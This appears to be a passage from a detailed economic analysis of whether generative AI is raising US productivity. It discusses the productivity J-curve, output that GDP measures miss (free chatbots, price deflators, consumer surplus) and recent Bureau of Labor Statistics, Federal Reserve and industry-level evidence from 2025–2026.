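A sceptic could object that the J-curve fits any result, because its supporters can credit AI if productivity rises and say that firms are still investing if it doesn't. When Lichtenberg asked what would prove that the gains had arrived, Kalyani said that nobody knows in advance, which does little to answer the objection. A 2018 calculation by Brynjolfsson and colleagues also shows how flexible the explanation can be. They found that AI could account for a $107 billion shortfall in American output in 2017 if every dollar of recorded AI investment came with $2.70 to $4.10 of hidden investment, but nobody had measured the hidden investment.

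Under the formula, however, hidden investment lowers measured growth only while it is increasing. To hide one percentage point of growth every year, it would have to rise by at least 1% of output every year, reaching 5% of output after five years. If it consisted entirely of staff time, and labour receives 60% of national income, that would be about 8% of all paid hours. This is more than three hours of a 40-hour week, and more time than the average American worker now spends using AI. Hiding a few tenths of a percentage point a year for several years is much more plausible.

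Spending on AI gives another rough check. Baslandze and colleagues found that the typical firm expected to spend about $260 to $360 per employee on AI in 2026. If each dollar came with another ten dollars of hidden investment, as estimated for computers, the hidden investment would be around $3,000 per employee, or less than 2% of what an average American worker produces in a year. If that investment had grown from zero over three years, it would have lowered measured growth by about half a percentage point a year. That is probably near the upper limit, since few firms seem to have reorganised as thoroughly as the leading computer users of the 1990s.

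Several findings would count against the J-curve:

- Firms that trained staff and reorganised early turn out no more productive, some years later, than similar firms that only bought subscriptions.
- Spending on training and reorganisation levels off, but measured productivity does not rise.
- Executives are still talking almost entirely about future gains at the end of the decade.
- Firms that report no gain turn out to have spent hardly any time on training or new procedures, so there was no hidden investment to explain the missing gain.

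All of these tests require data on the same firms over several years, which national figures alone do not provide. The data must include the time staff spend on training and reorganisation, which few surveys measure.

Brynjolfsson has argued that the United States is already moving from investing in AI to benefiting from it, as Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Thousands of CEOs admit AI had no impact on employment or productivity*. If he is right, the theory implies that part of the recent rise in measured productivity growth is the return on earlier work that statisticians did not count, and that true TFP is growing more slowly than the figures suggest.

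### Whether the delay could be shorter this time

Kalyani says new technologies usually take 20 to 30 years to spread across firms, occupations and regions, and told Lichtenberg that it would be a huge change if AI took three to five. There are some reasons to expect a shorter delay for AI than for electricity or computers.

The main one is that most firms don't have to replace their buildings or machines. A factory owner in 1905 had to wait until a new plant was worth its cost, but the translation agency can use AI on the computers it already has and pays monthly for access to data centres that other companies build. Baslandze and colleagues report that subscriptions, services and training make up 65% of AI spending at smaller firms and 54% at larger ones. Competition also keeps prices down. According to Rogelberg, Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, has pointed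 out that a company with a new computer product in the 1980s could charge monopoly prices until others caught up, whereas developers of language models compete fiercely.

AI may also make reorganisation cheaper because, unlike an electric motor in a factory, it can help with the redesign. For example, an AI agent could compile a first draft of the glossary from old manuals, or write the software that connects the agency's records to the AI tool.

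Still, much of the work is not technical. The agency must persuade its clients to accept fewer checks and decide who is responsible for mistakes, and subscribing to the software does neither. The older factories in the study by McElheran and colleagues lost productivity partly because they dropped practices that worked, and a firm can make the same mistake with rented software. Rapid improvement in AI can also be a reason to wait, because procedures designed around this year's model may be out of date next year.

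The speed of adoption so far is not a strong reason to expect a short delay. The St. Louis Fed describes generative AI as spreading about as fast as personal computers did in the 1980s, and the faster productivity growth that economists associate with computers came only in the mid-1990s. Low spending per employee suggests that many firms have bought access to AI but have not started to reorganise. A delay of a few years seems plausible for a young software company with good data and few habits to change, but there is much less reason to expect AI to benefit a hospital or a forty-year-old factory sooner than computers did.

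## Output that the national accounts omit or undervalue

Some gains from AI never enter GDP, or enter it at too low a value, even when people use their saved time well. If a company offers a free chatbot, statisticians record no purchase. If a translation agency uses AI to catch more errors but charges the same price per page, they may record no extra output. Economists searched for such missing output after US productivity growth slowed in 2004, and found far too little to explain the slowdown. AI's effect so far is probably much smaller than that slowdown, so smaller measurement errors could hide a good part of AI's effect.

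Omitted output, like hidden investment, makes measured growth too low only while its share of total output is rising. If that share rises from 1% to 1.2% in a year, measured growth is too low by about 0.2 percentage points.

### Free chatbots and unpaid work at home

Someone who pays $20 a month for a chatbot adds $240 a year to household consumption, while someone who uses the free version adds nothing. If advertising pays for the free version, statisticians treat the chatbot company as selling a service to advertisers, not to users. *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?* (Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf, 2016) describes the same treatment for Google and Facebook. If investors pay for the free version, the company has costs but no sales. Productivity statistics include the hours that its staff and suppliers work to keep the service running, but not the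 answers it gives to users.

A free service can reduce GDP. If someone cancels a $15-a-month language course because a chatbot teaches her just as well, measured consumption falls by $180 a year, although she is no worse off. Output per hour may hardly change, because the language company eventually needs fewer hours of work too.

Doing unpaid work at home faster has no direct effect on GDP or measured productivity. A father who spends one hour instead of three appealing against a rejected insurance claim gains two hours, but the statistics count neither his letter as output nor his time as work. Byrne and colleagues compare free digital services to playing football with one's children. GDP includes the ball, but the game mostly takes the family's own time, so a better game makes people happier without making businesses more productive.

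Some economists have proposed counting advertising-funded media as household consumption. According to Byrne and colleagues, this would raise the level of American GDP by about 0.5% but hardly change its growth, because advertising is a small and fairly stable share of the economy.

### Quality that the deflator misses

Suppose the translation agency delivers 1,000 pages a year at $40 each, and AI then halves the errors. If the price stays at $40 and clients value each page 10% more, true output has risen by 10%. A deflator that tracks only the price per page shows no change, so statisticians record no growth in output or productivity. If AI made the pages worse instead, statisticians would overstate output.

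Changes in quality make software prices particularly hard to measure. Carollo and colleagues note that software prices have risen recently, perhaps partly because companies have added AI features. If a company adds a useful assistant to its program and charges 10% more, some of that increase pays for a better product. Statisticians who count the whole increase as inflation understate output.

The measured price trend for AI services depends heavily on the method. A matched-model index compares each product's price with its own price a month earlier. When a developer releases a model twice as good as the last one at the same price, the index does not fall, although customers get more for their money. A hedonic index estimates how prices vary with quality and tracks the price of a given level of quality.

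In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) calculated a matched-model price index and a hedonic one from 21,024 list prices that AI companies charged for access through other software. From January 2025 to July 2026, the matched-model index fell by about 7% a year and the hedonic index by about 40% (95% confidence interval: 10% to 59%). According to Zhu, the Bureau of Labor Statistics uses the matched-model method for software in the consumer price index, without a hedonic adjustment.

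The 40% figure is far from settled because it relies on test scores to measure quality, and some models may have been trained on the test questions. The prices are also per token, so a model that writes more tokens to do the same job costs more to use. Zhu found no clear fall in the quality-adjusted price per completed task, although the data on tasks were limited.

Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate that prices fall much faster, by 94% a year, so a dollar buys about sixteen times as much AI output as it did a year earlier. They follow the cheapest model at each level of performance and adjust for answers becoming longer. Their figure is a better guide to what a customer could save by always switching to the cheapest adequate model than to what customers actually paid.

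### Software for a firm's own use, and public services

When a firm's own programmers write software for it, there is no sale, so statisticians value the software at what it cost to make. Suppose an insurer spends $2 million a year on ten programmers, who build four internal tools. With AI they build eight. The recorded investment is still $2 million before adjustment for prices. The deflator used for that adjustment combines an index of programmers' pay and other costs with the price of packaged software, according to Byrne and colleagues, so it probably misses most of the gain. If the insurer instead halves the team and still gets four tools, recorded investment falls to $1 million.

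Output and labour productivity are then too low, but total factor productivity (TFP) may eventually be too high, as in the productivity J-curve, because statisticians also undercount the software as capital. Byrne and colleagues show that if the error lasts, true TFP growth differs from measured growth by:

> (investment's share of output − capital's share of income) × missed growth in investment

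If investment is 20% of output, capital earns a third of income, and statisticians miss 3 percentage points of investment growth a year, true output grows 0.6 points faster than measured. But capital's contribution to growth is 1 point higher than measured, so true total factor productivity growth is 0.4 points lower than measured.

Public services pose a similar problem because most have no market price, so their output is often valued at what it costs to provide. Suppose a benefits office spends $4 million a year on 50 employees, who process 40,000 claims. If AI helps them process 50,000, recorded output stays at about $4 million. If 40 people process the original 40,000 claims instead, recorded output falls by a fifth, although the public gets the same service for less money. Real GDP is too low in both cases, but the headline productivity series is unaffected.

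### AI that businesses buy

Firms use most AI services to make something else, so these services cancel out in GDP like other intermediate inputs. If a translation agency spends $50,000 on AI, GDP rises only if the agency produces more for its customers or if a worker it no longer needs produces something elsewhere.

Errors in the price of AI also cancel out. If statisticians underestimate how much AI the agency received for its money, they underestimate the AI company's output and the agency's inputs by the same amount. Measured total output is still right, but the AI company looks less productive than it is and the agency looks more productive. The errors don't cancel out for exports. When an American company sells AI to a German bank, no American buyer's inputs offset the error, so measured American output is too low.

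| Channel | Real GDP | Output per hour in business | When growth is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free chatbots | Excludes users' benefit by definition | Little affected | Not wrong as a measure of market output |
| Unpaid work at home | Unaffected | Unaffected | Never |
| Quality missed by the deflator | Too low | Too low | While the missed improvement continues |
| Software for own use | Too low | Too low | While programmers become more productive |
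| Public services | Too low | Unaffected, because the series excludes government | While offices become more efficient |
| AI bought by businesses | Right, except for exports | Right in total, except for exports | While the quality of exports is improving unnoticed |

### What chatbots are worth to consumers

Consumer surplus is the benefit people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. Someone who would pay at most $30 for a chatbot has a surplus of $10 if it costs $20, or $30 if it is free. GDP counts only what she pays. *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown* (Syverson, 2016) stresses that GDP has never measured consumer surplus for any product. Most households would pay far more than their water bill rather than go without water, but GDP includes only the bill.

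The first estimate of the consumer surplus from generative AI was $97 billion for 2024, compared with about $7 billion in American revenue for four of the main providers. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson published it in a Wall Street Journal article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025).

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked AI users whether they would give up all such tools for a month in exchange for money. Each person saw one amount, chosen at random from seven between $1 and $500. The share who refused each amount gives a demand curve, and the area under it is the average value per user.

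| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average value per user per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median value per user per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| Adult users | 99 million | 115 million |
| Total consumer surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* reports that the total had reached $183 billion by July 2026. The value per user had fallen slightly since March, so the increase came from new users.

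The average is about eleven times the median because a minority of users value AI very highly, so the total is sensitive to the largest amount the researchers offered. On the fitted curve for March 2026, nearly half of the $124.50 average comes from the range between $200 and $500. If the researchers had stopped at $200, the average would have been about $65 and the total roughly $90 billion. The $500 limit also omits some value, since 12% of respondents refused that offer.

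The growth between the first two surveys is also uncertain. For July 2025, the researchers used an adoption rate of 48% from early that year, although the same source gives 55% for August. Using 55% would raise the July 2025 total to about $133 billion and reduce the increase over the following year from $67 billion to about $50 billion.

Respondents to these surveys did not actually have to give up anything, and hypothetical answers can differ from real choices. Nearly half of the March respondents also used AI for work, so some of the value they reported probably came from easier or better work. Adding all of that value to the time savings from worker surveys would count part of the benefit twice.

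The benefit of generative AI to consumers is probably large compared with what they pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an estimate of $14.2 billion for worldwide revenue from consumers in 2025. They propose a separate measure, GDP-B, that would include the benefits of new and free goods. It would help judge whether people are better off, but a rise in GDP-B would not show that businesses produce more per hour.

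### Whether cheaper output hides the gain

Serdar Ozkan, one of the economists behind the St. Louis Fed's study of earnings calls, suggested a more general reason for missing gains when the study came out in July 2026. He told Lichtenberg that when AI makes something abundant, it probably also makes it less valuable. Anyone can now produce an advert or an animation, so both sell for less than they used to. In Lichtenberg's account, real gains could therefore be "structurally invisible", because falling prices cancel them out. The study does not make or test this argument.

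Falling prices alone do not hide a productivity gain. Suppose a translation agency produces 1,000 pages in 500 hours and sells them for $40 each. AI halves the time, competition halves the price, and clients still order 1,000 pages.

| | Before AI | With AI, deflator correct | With AI, deflator misses the lower price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sales | $40,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Output at the old price | $40,000 | $40,000 | $20,000 |
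| Hours | 500 | 250 | 250 |
| Output per hour | $80 | $160 | $80 |

Translation sales fall by half whether or not the deflator is correct, but the gain disappears from measured output only if the deflator is wrong. With sales lower, further productivity gains in translation would add less to national growth, but this is Baumol's cost disease rather than unmeasured output.

Ozkan's argument is stronger where people stop buying the product. A family that used to pay for translations may now use a free chatbot, and the benefit becomes consumer surplus. When a business does the same, its costs fall, so the gain should appear in its profits or in lower prices for its customers. If an advert is worth less because every competitor has a similar one, there may be little gain for the national accounts to omit.

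### The search for missing output after 2004

American labour productivity grew by 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004, but by only 1.3% a year from 2005 to late 2015. Smartphones, social networks and free online maps spread in the same period, and some economists suspected that the slowdown was an error in the statistics. Syverson calculated that, to explain the whole slowdown, the statistics would have to have missed about $2.7 trillion of output in 2015, or $8,400 per person.

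He then tested the idea in four ways:

- The slowdown occurred in dozens of countries, and it was no larger in countries where digital technology made up more of the economy.
- The highest estimate of the internet's benefit to consumers was less than a third of the missing output, and most estimates were below a tenth.
- To account for all the missing output, true labour productivity in the industries that make and service digital technology would have had to rise by 363% in 11 years.
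- If firms were paying workers to make free products, national income would exceed measured output. It did, but the gap opened in 1998, before the slowdown, and came from high profits instead of wages.

Syverson considered none of these tests decisive, but together they make it hard to believe that mismeasurement explains much of the slowdown.

Byrne and colleagues corrected the official figures by using better price indexes for computers, communications equipment and software and adding some uncounted intangible investment. This raised labour productivity growth by about 0.5 percentage points a year for 1995–2004 but by only about 0.2 points for 2004–2014, so the slowdown between the two periods became larger. Statisticians had missed a lot of quality improvement in the 1990s too, when the United States made more of the equipment itself. Computers and communications equipment fell from 2.9%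 of business value added in the late 1990s to 0.5% by 2014.

### Whether the same reasoning holds for AI

Syverson's size comparison still rules out a large hidden boom. US GDP is now about $31 trillion, so to understate growth by one percentage point, the statistics would have to miss about $310 billion of additional output every year. The consumer benefit from generative AI rose by $50–67 billion in the year to July 2026, or about 0.2% of GDP, and even perfectly measured GDP would not include it.

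Consumer spending on AI is also too small to account for much missing output. Even if Americans had paid all $14.2 billion of consumer revenue in 2025, it would have been less than 0.05% of GDP. A deflator that missed a 40% fall in price would have lowered measured GDP growth by less than 0.03 percentage points. If the price fell by Korinek and McKelvey's 94%, the error could reach a few tenths of a percentage point. But that would mean users got sixteen times as much for their money in a year, while the value they put on AI rose by only 27% between the two surveys. Korinek and McKelvey caution that better test scores may not bring an equal increase in economic value.

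The argument about domestic production is weaker for AI. By 2014 the United States imported most of its computers, so errors in their prices had little effect on measured American output. American companies develop many of the leading AI models and sell them abroad. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that spending on computing for AI in the United States rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $219 billion in 2025. Only part of this supports exports or other final sales, but a given error in AI prices affects measured output more than it would if the country imported its AI.

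Software is the most likely place for a sizeable error. Byrne and colleagues tested the effect of assuming that true software prices had fallen 5% a year faster than the official ones after 2004. This added about 0.1 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth. If AI now lowers the true cost of software by 10–20% a year more than the deflator shows, the same arithmetic gives 0.2–0.4 points. The upper end seems too high, because finished releases have increased much less than the amount of code.

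An error of 0.2 points could not have explained a slowdown of 1.5 points. But AI adds only about 0.2 points a year to output per hour if workers and employers turn half of the saved time into output, so mismeasurement could hide a substantial part of AI's effect, though not a boom. Statisticians were missing improvements long before ChatGPT. For example, the consumer price index first included mobile phones about a decade after they appeared, when their price had already fallen by roughly 80%. Mismeasurement would therefore explain a gap between AI's true and measured effects only to the extent that mismeasurement has grown.

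Korinek and McKelvey think AI could eventually cause much larger measurement errors than computers or the internet did, because it may not need human workers alongside it. If AI systems ran whole businesses, output could grow very quickly in products that statisticians have little experience of pricing. That is a reasonable concern for the future, but people still do most of the work around AI, which limits how much extra output the accounts can miss.

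### What statistical agencies are changing

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) announced in June 2026 that it would publish experimental statistics that year on how much of the economy consists of producing AI, including activities such as building data centres, developing algorithms and supplying energy (Arora, 2026). These statistics would measure the size of the AI industry, but not how much time AI saves an accountant or a nurse.

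Even AI's direct contribution to GDP is difficult to measure with existing data. In *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP*, Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2026) note that the detailed tables of the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) distinguish three types of blade for powered circular saws but have no category solely for AI. The tables group AI chips with other chips, and AI software with other software. The government also has no price data specifically for AI products, so the BEA would probably have to rely on private sources. Highfill and colleagues expect that adding AI to government surveys would take many years.

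The 2025 edition of the System of National Accounts, the international standard for calculating GDP, now treats data that firms collect and use in production as an asset, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). If the translation agency spends $30,000 compiling a database of past translations, statisticians following the new standard would record $30,000 of investment, which would raise GDP. But they would still value the database at cost, so they could miss the gain if AI let the agency compile twice as much for the same money. The BEA's *Digital Economy* page lists two papers from March 2026 that prepare for such a change. One estimates the data assets American firms have produced for themselves since 1997, and the other estimates the effect on productivity growth.

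Zhu cites a proposal by Christos Makridis and Brynjolfsson to adjust software price indexes with AI test scores. Zhu's results show that this would be difficult, because the adjustment depends on how much better one model is than another, and the tests are much more reliable for ranking models. When Zhu removed six tests that models may have seen in training, the ranking barely changed, but the estimated annual fall in prices shrank by more than half under two of the three statistical methods.

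## What productivity statistics show so far

American output per hour has grown by about 2.5% a year since early 2023, compared with 1.5% a year from 2005 to 2022. More than half of the increase came from extra equipment and from firms using their workers and equipment more intensively. Much of it also came from a few industries, some of which build or sell AI. The use of AI has probably added something too, but surveys imply an amount so small that ordinary revisions to the statistics can hide it.

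### The latest quarter

In December the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its estimate of productivity growth in the third quarter of 2026 from an annual rate of 3.6% to 4.9%, the highest since the third quarter of 2020. It also raised its estimate for the full year from the 2.1% reported in its *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* to 2.4%.

Worker surveys imply that AI has recently added 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour, depending on how much of the saved time goes into producing more. That would raise output per hour by at most 0.1% in a quarter. The routine December revision raised the estimated level of output per hour by 0.3%, at least three times AI's implied quarterly effect.

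Growth in total output is just as uneven. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) reports that GDP grew at an annual rate of 0.1% in the first quarter of 2025, 4% in the second and 0.2% in the fourth, then 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026. The use of AI at work did not change that abruptly. *AI, Productivity, and Rates* (Klein, 2026) points out that statisticians calculate output per hour from separate series for spending, prices and hours worked, each with its own errors.

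Estimates of productivity growth are more reliable over longer periods. An error of 0.3% in the level of output per hour changes one year's growth by 0.3 percentage points, but changes average annual growth over three and a half years by less than 0.1 points.

Someone could also cite official figures for or against an AI boom, depending on the series they chose. Over the year to the third quarter, productivity rose by 5.0% in nonfinancial corporations and fell by 0.1% in manufacturing, according to the same December release.

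### How much faster productivity is growing

Most comparisons find that growth has risen by about one percentage point.

| Source | Earlier growth per year | Recent growth per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| San Francisco Fed, business sector | 1.5% (2005–2022) | 2.5% (early 2023 to mid-2026) |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics, nonfarm business | 1.5% (end of 2007 to end of 2019) | 2.3% (end of 2019 to third quarter of 2026) |
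| CSIS | 1.3% (2013–2019) | 2.4% (since 2022) |

The last row comes from *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The paper argues that the data are too limited to show that new technology caused the increase.

The starting date affects the result because the pandemic distorted the figures. Syverson (2026), in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, shows productivity rising sharply at the height of the pandemic and then falling back. Syverson thinks most of this was spurious, caused by changes in who was working and how intensively. A period that begins in early 2023, just after the fall, may therefore slightly overstate the increase. Measuring from the end of 2019 avoids this problem and still gives 2.3%, so most of the increase remains.

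US productivity growth of 2.3% is well above the rate of the 2010s and nearly the same as the 2.2% average since 1947, but below the 3.3% a year of 1996–2004. In August, before the strong third quarter, Klein calculated that output per hour had risen by about 2% over the previous year, only slightly faster than its trend from 2004 to 2019.

### Capital, utilisation and TFP

In a San Francisco Fed breakdown of growth since early 2023, Li uses the growth accounting described at the start and counts utilisation as a separate source. Capital investment and heavier utilisation together contributed 1.3 percentage points a year, nearly double their earlier contribution. Total factor productivity (TFP) contributed 0.7 points, up from 0.5. Worker skills account for the rest.

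| Source | 2005–2022 | Early 2023 to mid-2026 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capital and utilisation | about 0.7 | 1.3 | about +0.6 |
| Worker skills (the remainder) | about 0.3 | about 0.5 | about +0.2 |
| TFP, adjusted for utilisation | 0.5 | 0.7 | +0.2 |
| Output per hour | 1.5 | 2.5 | +1.0 |

During the 1996–2004 boom, total factor productivity (TFP) grew by 2% a year and accounted for well over half of labor productivity growth, but since 2023 it has accounted for little more than a quarter.

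The sources of growth also differ in how long they can last. Capital can add to growth for as long as capital per hour keeps rising, but rising utilisation stops adding to growth once half-idle factories are running at full capacity.

An AI tool that lets an accountant finish a report sooner should mainly raise TFP, so the 0.2-point increase in TFP growth is the figure most relevant to the gains found in experiments. Worker surveys imply that time savings from generative AI rose from almost nothing at the end of 2022 to 2.2% of work hours by mid-2026. If half of that time became output, it would have added about 0.2 points a year to TFP growth, about equal to the whole increase. If all of it did, it would have added nearly 0.4 points, and TFP growth from other sources must have slowed.

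The match could easily be a coincidence, since TFP also includes any errors in the other estimates. Still, the official figures are consistent with an AI effect of this size, which people sometimes overlook when they say that AI is missing from the statistics.

### Whether a period of high growth has begun

Economists at the San Francisco Fed also used a statistical model to judge whether the faster growth is likely to last. The model assumes the economy switches between long periods of high and low productivity growth, and it uses the growth figures to calculate the probability that the economy is in one or the other.

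A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose productivity grows by 3% a year on average in a high-growth period and 1.5% in a low-growth one, and that quarterly figures scatter around these averages with a standard deviation of 3 points. If x is the growth rate in a quarter, that quarter changes the odds of being in a high-growth period as follows:

> new odds = old odds × e^((x − 2.25)/6)

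Starting from even odds, a quarter with 3.6% growth raises the probability to 56%, and a quarter with 4.9% growth raises it to 61%. Fourteen quarters averaging 2.5% raise it only to 64%, because 2.5% is barely above the midpoint between the two averages. If the same fourteen quarters averaged 2.0%, the probability would fall to 36%. Even with three and a half years of data, a half-point difference in average growth therefore changes which of the two averages is more likely.

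Using data up to the end of 2025, the San Francisco Fed estimated a 57% probability of a high-growth period based on labour productivity and a 21% probability based on TFP adjusted for utilisation. A similar model in the Cleveland Fed's *Is High Productivity Growth Returning?* (2025) gave a probability of about 40% in January 2025. The evidence for faster growth in output per hour has probably strengthened since then, though the two models are not identical.

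The gap between 57% and 21% is what one would expect if investment, rather than greater efficiency, had caused most of the recent growth, but it doesn't rule out a boom. The San Francisco Fed's economists reran their model using data only up to 1997, when the computer boom had already begun. Both probabilities were rising then, and the one based on labour productivity was also the higher of the two. With later data, both measures clearly place the mid-1990s in a high-growth period. The economists see this as a reason for cautious optimism, but it is a single precedent, which they chose because they knew a boom had followed.

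### How data centres raise output per hour

Much of the recent growth comes from investment, which includes a great deal of spending on AI. BMO, a Canadian bank, reports that the six largest American data-centre companies plan to invest more than $800 billion in 2026.

This spending can raise GDP and output per hour while companies are still building. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a data centre, including $6 billion on imported servers. Investment rises by $10 billion and imports by $6 billion, so the direct addition to GDP is $4 billion. This is a net gain only if the builders and suppliers would otherwise have produced less. If the builders would have put up warehouses instead, GDP is no higher. But if a maker of electrical equipment had idle machines and underused staff, its output rises faster than its hours, and productivity growth increases because it uses its existing capacity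 more fully.

A finished data centre raises output per hour in another way. Suppose an economy produces $1,000 billion a year in 10 billion hours of work, or $100 an hour. A new data centre with 500 staff adds $5 billion a year by selling computing to foreign customers. Output per hour rises to about $100.50, a gain of 0.5%, although everyone else works as before. Growth accounting attributes most of this gain to capital.

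When American businesses buy the computing instead, it adds to GDP only if it helps them produce more. Computing that a developer uses to train a model is an exception, because statisticians can count the model as an investment, which raises GDP whether or not the model proves useful.

*The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) estimates how much the AI investment boom has added to GDP growth. It adds up spending on software, data centres, power facilities and computer equipment, then subtracts estimated net imports. The total also includes ordinary office computers and software. From the start of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026, the contribution was substantial overall but varied a lot, and in some quarters imports offset much of the investment.

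Imported servers add little to GDP when a company buys them, but they still add to the country's capital stock. They can therefore raise capital per hour worked by a large amount even in a quarter when they seem to contribute little to GDP growth.

Investment adds to GDP growth only while it is rising. If net spending on data centres goes from 1% to 1.5% of GDP in a year, it adds about half a percentage point to growth. If spending then stays at 1.5%, it adds almost nothing the next year. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI’s boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says*, reports that Goldman Sachs economists expect the boost to growth to start fading soon. Capital per hour worked would keep rising for a while after that, because companies would still be adding more servers than they retired.

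### Which industries account for the gains

If AI is making its users more productive, productivity should have accelerated most in the industries that use AI most. In the Kansas City Fed study *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, Çakır Melek and Miller (2026) tested this by combining quarterly industry data with the Census Bureau's survey of AI use.

Researchers found that industries with more AI use had faster productivity growth between late 2023 and mid-2025. Output per hour grew about 2 percentage points a year faster in industries where the share of firms using AI was 10 percentage points higher. AI use accounted for 19% of the differences in productivity growth between industries.

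But some of these industries were growing quickly long before ChatGPT, so Çakır Melek and Miller also looked at how much each industry's contribution to national growth had changed since the 2010s. On this measure, the relationship almost disappears. A 10-point difference in AI use goes with only 0.04 points of extra contribution, and AI use accounts for less than 3% of the variation. Manufacturing's contribution, for instance, rose more than that of the information industry, where far more firms use AI.

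The second comparison is the better test because it removes differences that existed before generative AI, but it can still miss gains from AI. An industry's contribution depends on its size as well as its growth, so a small industry would contribute little even if AI had transformed it. The data also end in mid-2025, when workers used AI for fewer hours than they do now.

Li reached a similar conclusion by comparing 2024–2025 with 2006–2019. Of the four sectors with the highest AI use (professional services, information, finance and education), only professional services clearly increased its contribution to national productivity growth. Soto and colleagues found that productivity had grown faster in groups of industries more exposed to AI, but that the trends had been fairly steady for years.

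The gains are unusually concentrated. Çakır Melek and Miller ranked industries by their contribution to productivity growth from late 2022 to mid-2025. Gains and losses cancelled out among the lowest-ranked industries, which make up 64% of the economy, so the remaining 36% produced all of the net growth. Retail, information, professional services and real estate contributed most. These industries also led in the 2010s, but their contributions have since nearly doubled on average.

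Research by the investment bank Morgan Stanley links this concentration more closely to AI. Fortune (2026) reports that the quarter of industries most exposed to AI contributed 1.7 percentage points of the 2.4% productivity growth in 2025, up from 0.7 points a year earlier. *美国约83%的生产率增长来自12个高AI暴露行业*, from the Chinese financial news site 中金在线 (2026), reports that by November the bank credited 12 highly exposed industries with about 83% of growth, while the other 52 grew weakly or shrank. Morgan Stanley attributed the growth mainly to capital investment.

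Morgan Stanley's figures are the best industry evidence for an AI effect, but the increase they show is too large to have come mostly from the use of AI. The contribution of the exposed industries rose by a full point in a year, while the time savings workers report in surveys could have added at most about 0.4 points across the whole economy. The exposed industries also include firms that sell AI as well as firms that use it, so a software company that doubles its sales of AI services raises their output even if its own staff work as they always have.

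### The information sector

The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026) calculates that output per worker in the information sector, which includes data centres, rose by 13.7% in the year to mid-2026, compared with 2.2% in the economy as a whole. The St. Louis Fed thinks this could be an early sign of gains from AI.

The sector has only 1.8% of American jobs, but each worker produces about four times the national average, so it accounts for roughly 7% of output in these figures. Its output per worker had already been growing quickly, by an average of 7.7% a year since 2010. Growth above that average is about 6 points, and 6% of 7% adds about 0.4 points to national growth in output per worker. That is a large contribution from so few people, although the sector's share of GDP at current prices is somewhat smaller, which would reduce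 the estimate.

Time saved by AI can explain only a small part of the rise in output per job in the information sector. In early 2026, information workers said that AI saved them 4.1% of their hours, which would have raised their output per hour by about 4% if they had turned all of that time into output. Human Resources Director's *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (2026) reports that the sector's real output rose by 35% between the end of 2022 and mid-2026, while its payroll employment fell by 10%. Output per job therefore rose by about 50%, more than ten times what the time savings could account for.

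The rest could come partly from software companies, which can sell to twice as many customers without doubling their staff, and from data centres, which need very few people for the amount they earn. Automated AI use, which worker surveys miss, may also have contributed. Job cuts account for about a quarter of the rise in output per job, and some of those cuts may have reversed hiring from the pandemic years.

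Human Resources Director also describes a broader calculation by Eric Basmajian, who runs the research firm EPB. He combined the information, professional services and finance sectors and found that their output per worker had grown by about 5% a year since the end of 2022, up from an earlier trend of 2.2%. In the rest of the private economy, growth in output per worker rose from 0.9% to 1.4%. The three sectors produce about a quarter of private output, so they account for roughly 0.7 percentage points of the acceleration, and the rest of the private economy accounts for about 0.4.

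This result is more favourable to AI than Li's. Basmajian compares the years since the end of 2022 with 2005–2022, while Li compares 2024–2025 with 2006–2019 and so leaves out the pandemic. Basmajian also measures output per worker instead of per hour, and combines sectors that Li looked at separately. Such choices can reverse the result, which is a reason not to rely on any single industry comparison.

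### Economists who see AI in the figures, and those who don't

In a February 2026 Financial Times article, Erik Brynjolfsson made the best-known case that AI is already raising national productivity. According to Fortune, he pointed to a revision that cut the estimate of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, compared with 1.46 million in 2024. The economy had kept growing, so each worker must have produced more. The Decoder reports that he put productivity growth in 2025 at about 2.7%, nearly double the average of the previous decade.

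Some of Brynjolfsson's claims have not held up. Official productivity growth for private nonfarm businesses in 2025 is 2.2%, and GDP barely grew in the last quarter of that year. He was right that output was growing with few additional workers, and productivity has continued to grow by more than 2% a year since. But more equipment would also raise output per worker, so this growth may not come from better use of AI.

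His interpretation is also hard to reconcile with TFP growth. If businesses were already benefiting from their earlier hidden investment, as he believes, the J-curve would be raising measured TFP growth, yet it has been only 0.7% a year. Perhaps some firms are benefiting while many others are still increasing their hidden investment, which would lower the measured average. We cannot tell from the national figures whether this is happening or the effect is simply small.

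Carollo and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, attribute the increase mostly to causes that predate generative AI. They finished most of their analysis in June 2026, before the strong third quarter. But they expect the technology to eventually have large and lasting effects on productivity.

The timing suggests that AI was not the main cause of the pickup in productivity growth. The pickup began in early 2023, when few people had used ChatGPT at work. If AI were the main cause, growth should have kept rising as more people used it. Instead, business productivity grew by 2.4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, about the same as the average since early 2023, although the share of work hours assisted by AI had risen by half since late 2024. AI may still have begun to contribute just as the original causes faded. If it had replaced 0.3 percentage points of growth from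 other sources, the overall productivity figures would be the same.

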